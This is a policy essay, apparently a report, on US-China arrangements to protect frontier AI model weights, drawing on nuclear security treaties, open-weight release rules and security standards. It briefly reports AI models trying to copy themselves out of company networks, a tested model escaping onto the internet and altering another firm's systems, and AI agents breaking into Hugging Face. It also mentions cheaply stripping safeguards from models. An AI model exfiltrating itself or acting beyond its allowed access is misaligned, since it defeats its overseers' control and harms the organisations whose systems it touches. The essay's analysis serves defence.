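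RAND's classes also cover only human thieves. Thiergart and colleagues consider models that try to copy themselves out of a company's network. They treat this as a distinct form of insider threat and find that many of the defences are the same as those against states. Bessent's list of threats in September included AI agents that nobody can control, so the two governments may find this danger easier to discuss than espionage.

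Rival states could also promise not to steal each other's model weights. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. That agreement has lasted through several crises, but both countries would know at once if a reactor were bombed, whereas the theft of a model's weights might never be discovered. Neither side could then tell whether the other was keeping its word. Obama and Xi's 2015 pledge against stealing business secrets by hacking had the same weakness. A list of the places that hold weights would also be useful to spies.

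Checking on states takes far more intrusive measures than guarding against criminals. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers a different kind of agreement, one that limits AI research, and lists secret state projects among the main threats to it. Its 28 possible measures include whistleblower rewards, interviews with researchers and international search warrants. The warrants could follow the chemical weapons treaty, which lets member states request short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, though none has ever done so. The two governments disagree even about what to call their dialogue and are a long way from accepting such searches.

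### Is it worth much without the main thief?

Rohlfing has objected to the gap in the nuclear rules, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2014 that nobody would trust international aviation "if regulations only applied to 15 percent of the planes that fly". Her objection applies even more strongly to weights, because similar rules would leave out the strongest expected thief. Thiergart and colleagues name the top operations of the most capable states as their primary adversary, and some officials in Washington already think of China first when they discuss stolen AI. An arrangement that added security at every AI company in both countries but left each side's best hackers free to attack them could look like a distraction.

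Nuclear security cooperation worked without covering military material or theft by states. Fifteen countries got rid of their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material after the nuclear security summits began, according to Neakrase, although the summits never covered most of the world's stock. This supports leaving military copies of a model out of a joint arrangement, but it gives much weaker support for leaving out theft by states. A government that could organise a raid on a foreign vault could usually enrich its own uranium, so few had much reason to steal any. The best-known suspected case involves a fuel plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, which could not account for at least 90 kg of highly enriched uranium in the 1960s. Some American officials believed that Israel had taken it, but nobody proved it. Leaving states out therefore weakened protection against nuclear theft only a little.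 It would weaken protection of model weights more, because a country a few months behind the leader in AI gains a great deal from copying the leader's best model.

Defences against criminals also hinder state spies. State hackers often start with the same simple methods that gangs use, such as stolen passwords, unpatched software or bribed employees. A company at SL3 would block many of these, and its records might reveal an intruder who would otherwise go unnoticed. The spies would then have to use rarer tools, which they risk losing if the company discovers how they work. The company would also have done part of the work needed to withstand states later.

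The extra cost alone would not deter a government determined to steal a particular model. The $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation is only about a twentieth of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. The extra cost matters more for less valuable targets, such as the fifth-best developer's model, because a spy agency with a limited number of skilled people may decide to use them elsewhere.

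Both governments would still need separate defences against each other, and would have to start on them early. Thiergart and colleagues give priority to requirements that take years to meet, such as new buildings and security features in chips. They also expect that companies may need government help with vetting staff. Neither government would want to discuss that vetting with the other. A sensible arrangement would leave each side free to do all this without reporting it.

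The arrangement would not protect American models from Chinese espionage or Chinese models from American espionage. Its purpose is to protect against criminals and insiders, and that remains worthwhile even though states spy on each other. An intelligence service that steals a model has reasons to keep it secret, whereas a criminal gang is likely to sell copies to anyone who pays. Espionage could still add to the criminal danger, because a gang could steal the model from the spy agency's server, and no arrangement will cover a copy that its holder cannot admit to having.

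## Openly released models

Two governments could protect every closed model in their countries, and criminals could still get a very capable one from a company that publishes its weights. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI publish the weights of many of their best models, and a few American companies publish some of theirs. Anyone can download these models, and the developers cannot recall them. The governments would therefore have to decide what companies may publish. How much that matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones in capability.

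### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding a closed model that an open one matches on the same tests and counting the time between their releases. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, collects such estimates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, compared Z.AI's GLM-5.2 with American models, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI test. The six-month gap for GLM-5.2 is calculated from release dates.

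| Tester | Open model | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
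| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, released August 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The British institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up at hacking by mid-2026. Its longest test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, and the testers made little effort to get the open models' best performance.

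Some of the shorter estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, from the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that developers can train on public test questions. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months gives eight months, which is what CAISI found for DeepSeek.

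The gap between open models and the frontier may also have widened since the spring. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and the institute warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match them. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Moonshot's new model significantly below the latest frontier models.

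### What protection buys

A gang that wants a model for breaking into company networks can steal the best closed model now, or wait for an open model to catch up and download that. If open models are six months behind, a theft on the day of release gives the gang a six-month head start, and a theft four months later gives it two months. Even if security were perfect, the gang could download a comparable open model six months after the closed model's release.

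Attackers who wait for openly released models can also run them cheaply. In the British tests, one long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

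A delay of a few months can still help defenders, who can fix flaws before criminals get the same ability, as American banks did with Mythos. The delay helps much less against pathogens, because there is no quick repair.

These calculations assume that somebody publishes a comparable model. If every leading developer kept the same dangerous ability out of its open models, protection would last until an outsider could train a model with that ability. That would probably take much longer, but a single developer that refused to take part would shorten the protection again. Since most of the leading open models are Chinese, such a limit would require more from Beijing than from Washington.

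### Why both governments favour open release

The American government's AI Action Plan endorses open models as a pillar of innovation, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper explain in The Wire China. They write that, for Beijing, open models speed up industrial modernisation and reduce the effect of American chip controls. Chinese companies made 41% of the models downloaded from Hugging Face, the largest Western site for open models.

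The US government has so far left open models alone. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government examine certain models shortly before release, and in August the White House told companies how the reviews would work. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relayed American press reports, the voluntary review applies only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that the White House did not plan to publish the rules.

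MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, traces the exemption for open-weight models partly to lobbying by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies. The campaign opposed restrictions that some officials wanted to place on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. MacCarthy points out that Meta could avoid the review by publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as it plans to do. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems.

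American officials worry about Chinese open models mainly because they fear American companies will come to depend on them. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites. The administration has not restricted the models themselves.

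In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but then said that AI must stay secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. By then, Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

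On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, companies would need a licence to export the weights of models that meet certain thresholds, such as having more than two trillion parameters or ranking among the world's top ten. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, mentions a third threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training. The size threshold would not cover Z.AI's much smaller GLM-5.4, though the ranking threshold might.

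A commerce ministry spokesperson justified the controls by citing the risk that non-state actors would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. Bessent described a similar danger in May.

The proposal would still allow open release. The ministry exempted technology that is already public and promised easier procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that, according to an account linked to state television, both companies had already registered and obtained open-source rights. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the controls were still a draft on 20 November, but that a temporary requirement to register exports was in force.

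Chinese companies have become more cautious without waiting for the final rules. Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their own models.

Either government might go further after a serious attack. Loke and Casper expect a disaster caused by an open model to turn the public in both countries against such models. Washington could also extend its review if an open model made a breakthrough, according to Xinhua. Beijing has a second motive, because it increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset, according to an analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson. With that motive, Beijing might keep a model from foreigners but still let it circulate in China, where criminals could get it.

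### Is open release safer than it looks?

Loke and Casper think open models are the most practical place for the two countries to start cooperating on AI. Researchers anywhere can download a model's weights and check whether it meets a standard, so neither side has to trust the other or enter its data centres. Both governments have an interest in doing this. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has examined 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper propose a joint technical working group that could later agree on standards for high-risk open models.

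The argument for open release is strongest when the goal is to check whether a rule has been broken. With a closed model, outsiders can test only what the developer lets them use. But if the other side can download the weights, so can everyone else, so a test that finds a dangerous ability comes too late to contain it.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access can reduce safety. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects people who lose legal access to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored tools. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips before American prosecutors broke it up. This case shows that buyers evade chip controls, but it is weaker evidence about models, because people can't share a model's weights unless the developer has published them or someone has stolen them.

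Gomes also notes that closed models can be tampered with. Researchers spent less than $0.20 to weaken the safeguards of an OpenAI model through the company's own customisation service. However, OpenAI can close a customer's account or change the service, which the publisher of an open model cannot do.

Open models help defenders as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

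### The nuclear bargain and its critics

Gomes's case is most persuasive on who would lose access. Only 30 countries host public cloud data centres with the chips that AI needs, and the United States and China have nearly as many such cloud regions as the rest of the world combined. A government elsewhere that wants to run a capable model on its own computers has little choice but to use an open one.

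Nuclear diplomats have dealt with a similar complaint since the 1950s. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology under international supervision, an idea that led to the founding of the IAEA. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed its parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

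India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and calls it discriminatory. China denounced it for years as a superpower monopoly, although it was one of the five states the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, and joined only in 1992. Many states that did join complain that the five have not disarmed and that export controls deny them technology they were promised. Sharing nuclear technology also created security risks. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the superpowers' fuel exports left highly enriched uranium in many countries.

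An American and Chinese limit on open models would invite the same objection as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides countries into haves and have-nots, with two haves instead of five. The limit would be fairer in one respect, because it would also stop American and Chinese companies from publishing their models. But those companies would still have the models, and everyone else would have to ask them for access.

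The two governments would need to offer something in return. They could guarantee foreign hospitals and banks the use of the best closed models for defence through the developer's service, which would keep the weights protected. They could also promise to release the weights of older models on a timetable. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a timetable for domestic reasons. Under its plan, American developers would regularly publish capable models that had passed independent tests, and in exchange they could cooperate on security without breaking competition law.

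### What the two governments could agree to publish

Setting no limit on open releases is the easiest policy because it requires no agreement. Joint protection would then be worth the effort only for models clearly ahead of the open ones, and defenders everywhere would need to make repairs within a few months.

Tests before release would require testers whom both governments accept, early access to each model and a rule for models that fail. MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail, with enforcement through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and Chinese cooperation where American law does not apply. Kimi K3 is a small precedent for such tests. Moonshot launched it as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and British and American testers assessed it in between. Eleven days is short, but the gap shows that a developer can leave time for outside tests.

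The testers would first have to remove a model's safeguards, as a criminal would, and agree on the type of criminal to imitate. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recommends describing the attacker by six attributes, including skill, money and time, before testing. RAND's OC3 class could supply most of that description. Even then, a pass would be weak evidence of safety, because tests can reveal danger but cannot prove safety, as the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February.

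Under staged release, a developer would offer the model as a service and publish the weights only after a fixed delay. The delay has to last until users have installed security fixes, which takes longer than writing them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Staged release would also need the kind of protection that the joint arrangement would provide, because the developer would have to guard the weights throughout the delay.

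A threshold above which nobody publishes model weights would be the hardest to agree on. It would need a shared list of dangerous abilities, a legal power in each country to stop a release, and the cooperation of any third country with a capable developer. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised limits on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for imposing them. China's draft licences could give Beijing the power to stop a release, while the American review is voluntary and excludes open models.

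The threshold would also have to be set before the first dangerous release. In August 2025, an open OpenAI model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and leading Chinese open models did about as well. Developers often judge a release by how much risk it adds to what is already available, so a new open model looks harmless once a similar one exists.

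Different rules may suit different abilities. Staged release makes sense for hacking, because defenders need the same tools as attackers and can use the delay. A permanent limit makes more sense for help with making pathogens, because few legitimate users need such a model without supervision and waiting does not make it safe. China's draft does not go that far. Akin's list of the AI technologies that the draft would ban companies from exporting outright includes programs that write malicious code but nothing about biological weapons.

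## A common standard that each state carries out

Rules on open release determine which models stay closed. The United States and China would then have to agree on how well companies must guard the closed ones, but neither would let the other write its security rules. Governments had the same problem with uranium, so they agreed on a general standard that each carried out through its own laws, regulator and guards.

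### The treaty's duty to protect

Each party to the amended Convention must maintain an "appropriate physical protection regime" for its civilian nuclear material and facilities. Under Article 2A, in the text printed in the Canada Treaty Series, the state has to prevent theft, find and recover missing material quickly, prevent sabotage, and limit the harm from radiation if sabotage succeeds. It must also apply twelve Fundamental Principles, lettered A to L. Several would suit a data centre as well as a reactor:

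- Under Principle E, the main responsibility for protection falls on the licence holder, such as the company that runs the plant.
- Principle G bases protection on the state's current evaluation of the threat.
- Principle H calls for a graded approach, with stricter rules where the material is more attractive to thieves or its theft would do more harm.
- Principle I, defence in depth, means several layers of protection that a thief has to beat.

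The treaty's wording gives states wide discretion. Parties apply the principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". They may exempt material that they reasonably decide does not need the regime, and they may withhold any information that would jeopardise their security. The treaty provides no inspectors to judge whether a regime is appropriate.

Because each state decides what "appropriate" means, the treaty was probably easier to join, and rivals can easily call it adequate. By the end of 2022, 131 countries had ratified the amendment, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023). The United States, China and Russia each called the treaty adequate at the 2022 review conference, and Russia's delegation added that it saw no need for new amendments or "broad interpretations".

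### The IAEA's recommendations

The details are in INFCIRC/225, a set of IAEA recommendations known by its document number. DFAT explains that the treaty and the recommendations developed in parallel. The treaty's drafters took their table of material categories from the first revision, and the fourth revision, in 1999, introduced the design basis threat. The amended treaty's preamble acknowledges such recommendations but does not oblige states to follow them.

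Because the detail is not in the treaty, the IAEA can update it without waiting for parliaments to ratify changes. The fifth revision, in 2011, was the first to recommend protecting computer systems against cyberattack and holding regular exercises in which guards face mock attackers. But updates are slow. Instructors were still teaching the fifth revision in April 2026, according to a timetable published by ICTP (2026), a physics centre in Trieste that runs a nuclear security school with the IAEA. An AI standard would be useless if it went fifteen years without an update.

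States that wanted more than advice signed a joint commitment, or "gift basket," at The Hague on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation, now circulated by the IAEA as INFCIRC/869. NTI's *INFCIRC 869 Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence* says this mattered because the signatories committed themselves to guidance that was not binding. They have to meet only the intent of the guidance, so they can use different locks or procedures that do the same job.

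The United States, Britain, France and Israel, four of the nine nuclear-armed states, were among the original signatories listed in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands*. Israel's arsenal is undeclared, so a government can evidently promise to guard its material well without saying how much it has.

China confirmed its commitment in a letter dated 26 May 2016, which the IAEA circulated that June. Switzerland also appears in a later list kept by the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), which trains nuclear security managers. China has accepted the binding part of the standard too. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from the State Council Information Office, includes the amendment in its list of treaties. For uranium, China has therefore already accepted a loose treaty and promised to follow voluntary guidance.

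### From kilograms to guards

A state that follows the recommendations first sorts its material by type and quantity. The categories below come from the treaty's second annex, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes the same table in its export rules, in *Appendix M to Part 110*.

| Material that has not been in a reactor | Category I | Category II | Category III |
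|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, under 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in HEU | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, under 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The 2005 amendment changed only two footnotes to this table, so the 1979 quantities are still in force. However, the treaty requires the protection levels attached to them only for international shipments. For material that stays within its borders, a state follows the same table because the IAEA recommends it.

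Suppose a research institute has 6 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The uranium contains 5.4 kg of uranium-235, which puts it in Category I. If the institute swaps it for 6 kg enriched to 19%, it has 1.1 kg of uranium-235 in a less dangerous form, and the material drops to Category III.

Category I starts well below the IAEA's 25 kg rule of thumb for a bomb, so someone stealing only from Category II stores would need at least six successful thefts to reach that amount.

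The second step is to define the design basis threat. Officials, usually with help from the police and intelligence services, specify the attackers' number, weapons and tools, and any help from insiders. Engineers then design the protection to defeat those attackers. In an older guide, the IAEA argued that basing the design directly on the specified threat gives confidence that the protection would work.

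Whether a site passes can depend on the description of the attackers. In an invented example, sensors detect six intruders at the fence. The intruders need twelve minutes to cut through the barriers to the vault, and armed guards arrive in eight, so the site passes. If the same six people have better cutting tools and reach the vault in seven minutes, the same site fails.

Finally, the state sets protection in proportion to the category. Under the treaty's first annex, Category III material stored during an international shipment must be kept in an area with controlled access. Category II adds constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few entrances. Category I adds trustworthiness checks for everyone who enters, and guards in close contact with a response force. During transport, Category I material also needs escorts who watch it constantly, a rule that the NRC (1987) copied into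 American regulations.

### Vague duties, secret threats and broken cameras

The standard can be vague. It calls for checks on people's trustworthiness but offers no guidance on how to do them, as Bunn, Holgate and colleagues point out in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, a critique written about a decade after the fifth revision. Practice varies widely. Hiroshima for Global Peace cites the Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2020 finding that only 35% of countries required all three of background checks, drug tests and psychological tests, while 20% required none.

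Belgium learned that a single check can miss insider threats. In 2014 somebody, probably an insider, sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor, and the case remains unsolved. During the investigation, the authorities found that two people with clearance for the plant's vital areas had left years earlier to fight for terrorists in Syria. Belgium then required more cameras and wider use of rules against working alone in sensitive places.

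States keep their design basis threats secret because thieves could use them to plan an attack. As a result, no government can tell whether its neighbour is preparing for two burglars or twenty trained soldiers, and both could follow the recommendations faithfully yet end up with very different protection. Bunn and colleagues want every state to guard Category I material against at least a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders who can split into teams, and both working together. A baseline of this kind can be public because it reveals only the minimum that each state defends against.

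A security system can also be well designed but work poorly in practice. During the Y-12 break-in, a camera was broken and alarms were not believed. Bunn and colleagues criticise the fifth revision for defining a test largely as a check that a system matches its design. They would rather have mock attackers try to defeat the system.

The Convention requires each party to send the IAEA its laws on protection, but only 64 countries had done so by the end of 2021, when about 127 had ratified the amendment. States have also published less about how they apply the fifth revision since the summits ended in 2016, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace.

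### Draft standards and laws for weights

The closest thing to INFCIRC/225 for model weights is the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026). Like the IAEA's recommendations, it is voluntary and technical. It builds on a catalogue of security controls that the US government already uses, and adds what a company would need to stop an operation that a state treats as a top priority.

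The weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas of a network that has no connection to the outside. Each enclave would be in a single building and run only approved, digitally signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a theft even if every other defence failed, and larger transfers would have to go on encrypted disks. At least two people with the highest of five staff clearances would have to be present in the secured rooms. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the data limit might make training one model across several sites infeasible, and they ask for ideas on how to do it.

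SL5 is far more than two rivals need against criminals, but how it assigns control matters for any joint standard. Each developer decides which of its models are dangerous enough to cover, and its own chief security officer certifies its buildings. A company that certifies itself has a commercial reason to be lenient. The Convention's Principle D calls instead for an independent regulator.

The draft also relies on American government manuals, including the rules for rooms where officials read secret intelligence, and Thiergart and colleagues thank a former NSA cybersecurity director, so a Chinese company could not easily adopt it. A joint standard would work better if it described results, such as how long a thief with given tools would need to copy the weights, and let each country choose its own manuals.

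The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", which is about as precise as the Convention's "appropriate" regime. The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice adds some detail. A developer that signs it must state what kinds of thieves it intends to keep out, including insiders and non-state outsiders. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final text omits it. Models less capable than one that anyone can download are exempt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and no leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

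American rules are less demanding. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew them that May, before most companies had to comply. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but sets no minimum level of security. The NSA and its partner agencies published voluntary guidance in 2024 on deploying AI systems securely, including how to store weights.

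China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, mainly cover model outputs and training data. The export licences proposed in October 2026 cover weights that a company deliberately sends abroad, not stolen weights. Chinese cybersecurity law does take a graded approach, however. Operators sort their computer systems into five levels by the harm a breach would do, and systems at the third level or above need regular outside assessments. China could add a duty to guard weights to this scheme without creating a new institution.

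### What developers claim

Developers have mostly described their security in their own terms, so their claims are hard to compare. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was protecting Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" standard, with more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists and most other non-state attackers. It seems similar to RAND's SL3, but it does not cover sophisticated insiders, whereas SL3 should stop a disloyal employee with real access.

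Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework uses RAND's levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help with serious cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, rising to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations don't describe the company's current security. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has its own categories, "High" and "Critical". xAI said in 2025 that its security could stop a motivated thief not working for a state.

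The strongest of these claims amount to something near SL3 against the kind of thief a joint arrangement would target. All of them come from the companies themselves. Belfield judged in September 2024 that nobody had reached SL3, but most of the claims are more recent, and an outsider has little evidence to tell whether the companies have improved since then or only describe themselves better.

### Sorting three invented models

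A joint standard for weights could follow the nuclear method but sort models by ability instead of kilograms. For example, a Category I model would let criminals do serious harm that they could not otherwise do, and would need SL3. A Category II model would noticeably help criminals do things they can already do, and would need SL2. A Category III model would be no more useful to a thief than one he could download, and would need only ordinary commercial security. Testers would remove each model's refusals before assessing it, and its most dangerous ability would decide its category.

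| Invented model | Test results | Category | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New general model, 2 trillion parameters | Completes a long simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts; knows only textbook biology | I | An earlier team with poorer tools saw one success in ten and would have chosen Category II |
| Small biology model, 20 billion parameters | Useless to a novice; saves a trained biologist months of work on a dangerous virus | I or II | The answer depends on whether the thieves have a biologist |
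| Last year's best model | Matches two models that anyone can download | III | A version with extra training in hacking scores much higher |

Two teams that test the general model may disagree about its category, whereas two laboratories that weigh and analyse the same uranium will agree closely. A developer that wants lighter rules can also test less thoroughly. The safest remedy is to put every new frontier model in Category I until tests justify moving it down. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4, applying the stricter standard before establishing that the model needed it.

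A rule based on file size would miss the small biology model. A rule based on ability cannot settle the model's category until the governments agree on which attacker to defend against. RAND's OC3 group has a million dollars and could hire a biologist, so a standard based on OC3 would put the model in Category I. A government that planned only for lone amateurs would put it in a lower category, and if that government kept its threat description secret, the other government would not know why.

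The last model shows that a category must be assigned to a particular set of weights, not to a product name, because companies keep several versions of a model and a thief would take the most useful one.

Nuclear experts have argued over similar cases for years. The treaty lets a state move spent reactor fuel down one category if the fuel gives off enough radiation to make it hard for a thief to handle. Bunn and colleagues think this should rarely apply unless the dose would incapacitate a thief before he finished, since some thieves would accept a fatal dose. A model's refusals are an even weaker barrier because removing them does not harm the thief, so they should never lower the model's category.

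They also reject a proposal by some Americans to guard fuel made of mixed plutonium and uranium no more strictly than low-enriched uranium. Separating the plutonium chemically is far simpler than enriching uranium to weapons grade. Similarly, a model that lacks a dangerous ability but could gain it with a few days of extra training should be in the category it would reach after that training, provided a criminal group could afford the training.

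### A minimum written into the text

If each government wrote its own secret threat description for weights, the arrangement would have the same blind spot as the nuclear rules. The two governments could instead agree in the shared text to defend against at least RAND's OC3 attacker, and each could privately prepare for stronger ones.

They would need to make one change, which is to combine the criminal group and the disloyal employee that RAND describes as alternatives. The baseline that Bunn and colleagues propose for uranium has the insider and the outsiders working together. A gang with a million dollars could pay someone who already has access to the weights, so a company that tested its defences against each threat separately could pass both tests and still lose its model to the two working together.

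## Reducing stocks of uranium and copies of weights

Every site that holds something worth stealing must meet the security standard, so one of the cheapest ways to improve security is to have fewer such sites. Since 1978, governments have been replacing the highly enriched uranium (HEU) they once sold to research reactors around the world, and taking much of it back. AI companies could keep fewer copies of their weights for the same reason.

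### How bomb-grade uranium reached universities

Research reactors make neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes, and many are on university campuses with little security. After Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share peaceful nuclear technology, the United States exported these reactors with low-enriched uranium (LEU), which contains less than 20% uranium-235 and is not directly usable in a weapon.

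By the 1960s scientists wanted more powerful reactors. Suppliers raised the enrichment of the fuel to 90% or more, although they could have developed a denser low-enriched fuel. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) soon fuelled most research reactors, including many that would have run well without it, and some operators later said they had not considered any other fuel. Between 1957 and 1996 the United States exported about 25.6 tonnes of HEU for peaceful use, containing enough uranium-235 for more than 700 bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb. From 1964 it reportedly sold some of this HEU without asking for the used fuel back. The Soviet Union supplied its own allies, and China later sold small reactors to five countries.

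India's nuclear test in 1974 made the exporters more cautious. In 1978 the United States began a programme to replace HEU in the research reactors it supplied, and the Soviet Union started a similar one. The main worry then was that governments would build bombs. Theft by terrorists became a much larger concern after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Converting a reactor and emptying its store

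Conversion has three steps, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2017). Engineers develop a low-enriched fuel for the reactor, the operator converts the reactor to run on it, and the fresh and used HEU is removed.

Designing the new fuel is the hard part, because the reactor's core cannot grow and scientists still want the same flow of neutrons. Pomper, a researcher at the James Martin Center, describes how engineers did this at a small Nigerian reactor. To make up for cutting the share of uranium-235 in the fuel from 90% to 13%, they redesigned the fuel rods to hold almost ten times as much uranium. The new core held nearly 40% more uranium-235 and performed as well as the old one, but a thief could not make a bomb from the fuel without enriching it further.

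The United States has taken back American-supplied fuel since 1996, but only from operators that commit to converting their reactors to low-enriched uranium. Russia has accepted Soviet-supplied fuel since 2002 and dilutes the unused highly enriched uranium to low-enriched uranium. Operators that could not convert, or did not think it worthwhile, closed their reactors. *Conversion of the Nigerian MNSR to Low Enriched Uranium Fuel* (Morman and Puig, 2019) reported that 71 reactors had converted and another 28 had shut by 2019. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* reports that 111 facilities had converted or shut by September 2025, a count that includes plants that make medical isotopes.

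Outsiders could check much of this, because American officials confirmed the closures and the country that received the fuel could examine it. Outsiders had more trouble learning how much HEU countries still had. More than 20 states promised in 2017 to reduce their civilian HEU and report on it regularly, but IPFM's *Countries* records that only Norway and Australia had done so.

### How many countries still hold it

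Kutchesfahani and Davenport wrote in 2018 that 22 countries had weapons-usable nuclear material, down from more than 50. Laura Holgate, the former American sherpa, gave a figure of 21 that year for highly enriched uranium only, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News* (2018). NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026) gives the newest count, 24 countries, and adds that 25 have got rid of all their material in the past two decades.

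The rise from 22 to 24 probably doesn't mean that two more countries have acquired material. NTI (2023) listed 22 countries in one of its security index's theft rankings, which covers only those with at least a kilogram, and the figure of 24 may include countries with less. Nine of the holders have nuclear weapons. RECNA (2024), a research centre at Nagasaki University, believes that 13 others hold HEU: Australia, Belarus, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Iran, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Africa and Syria.

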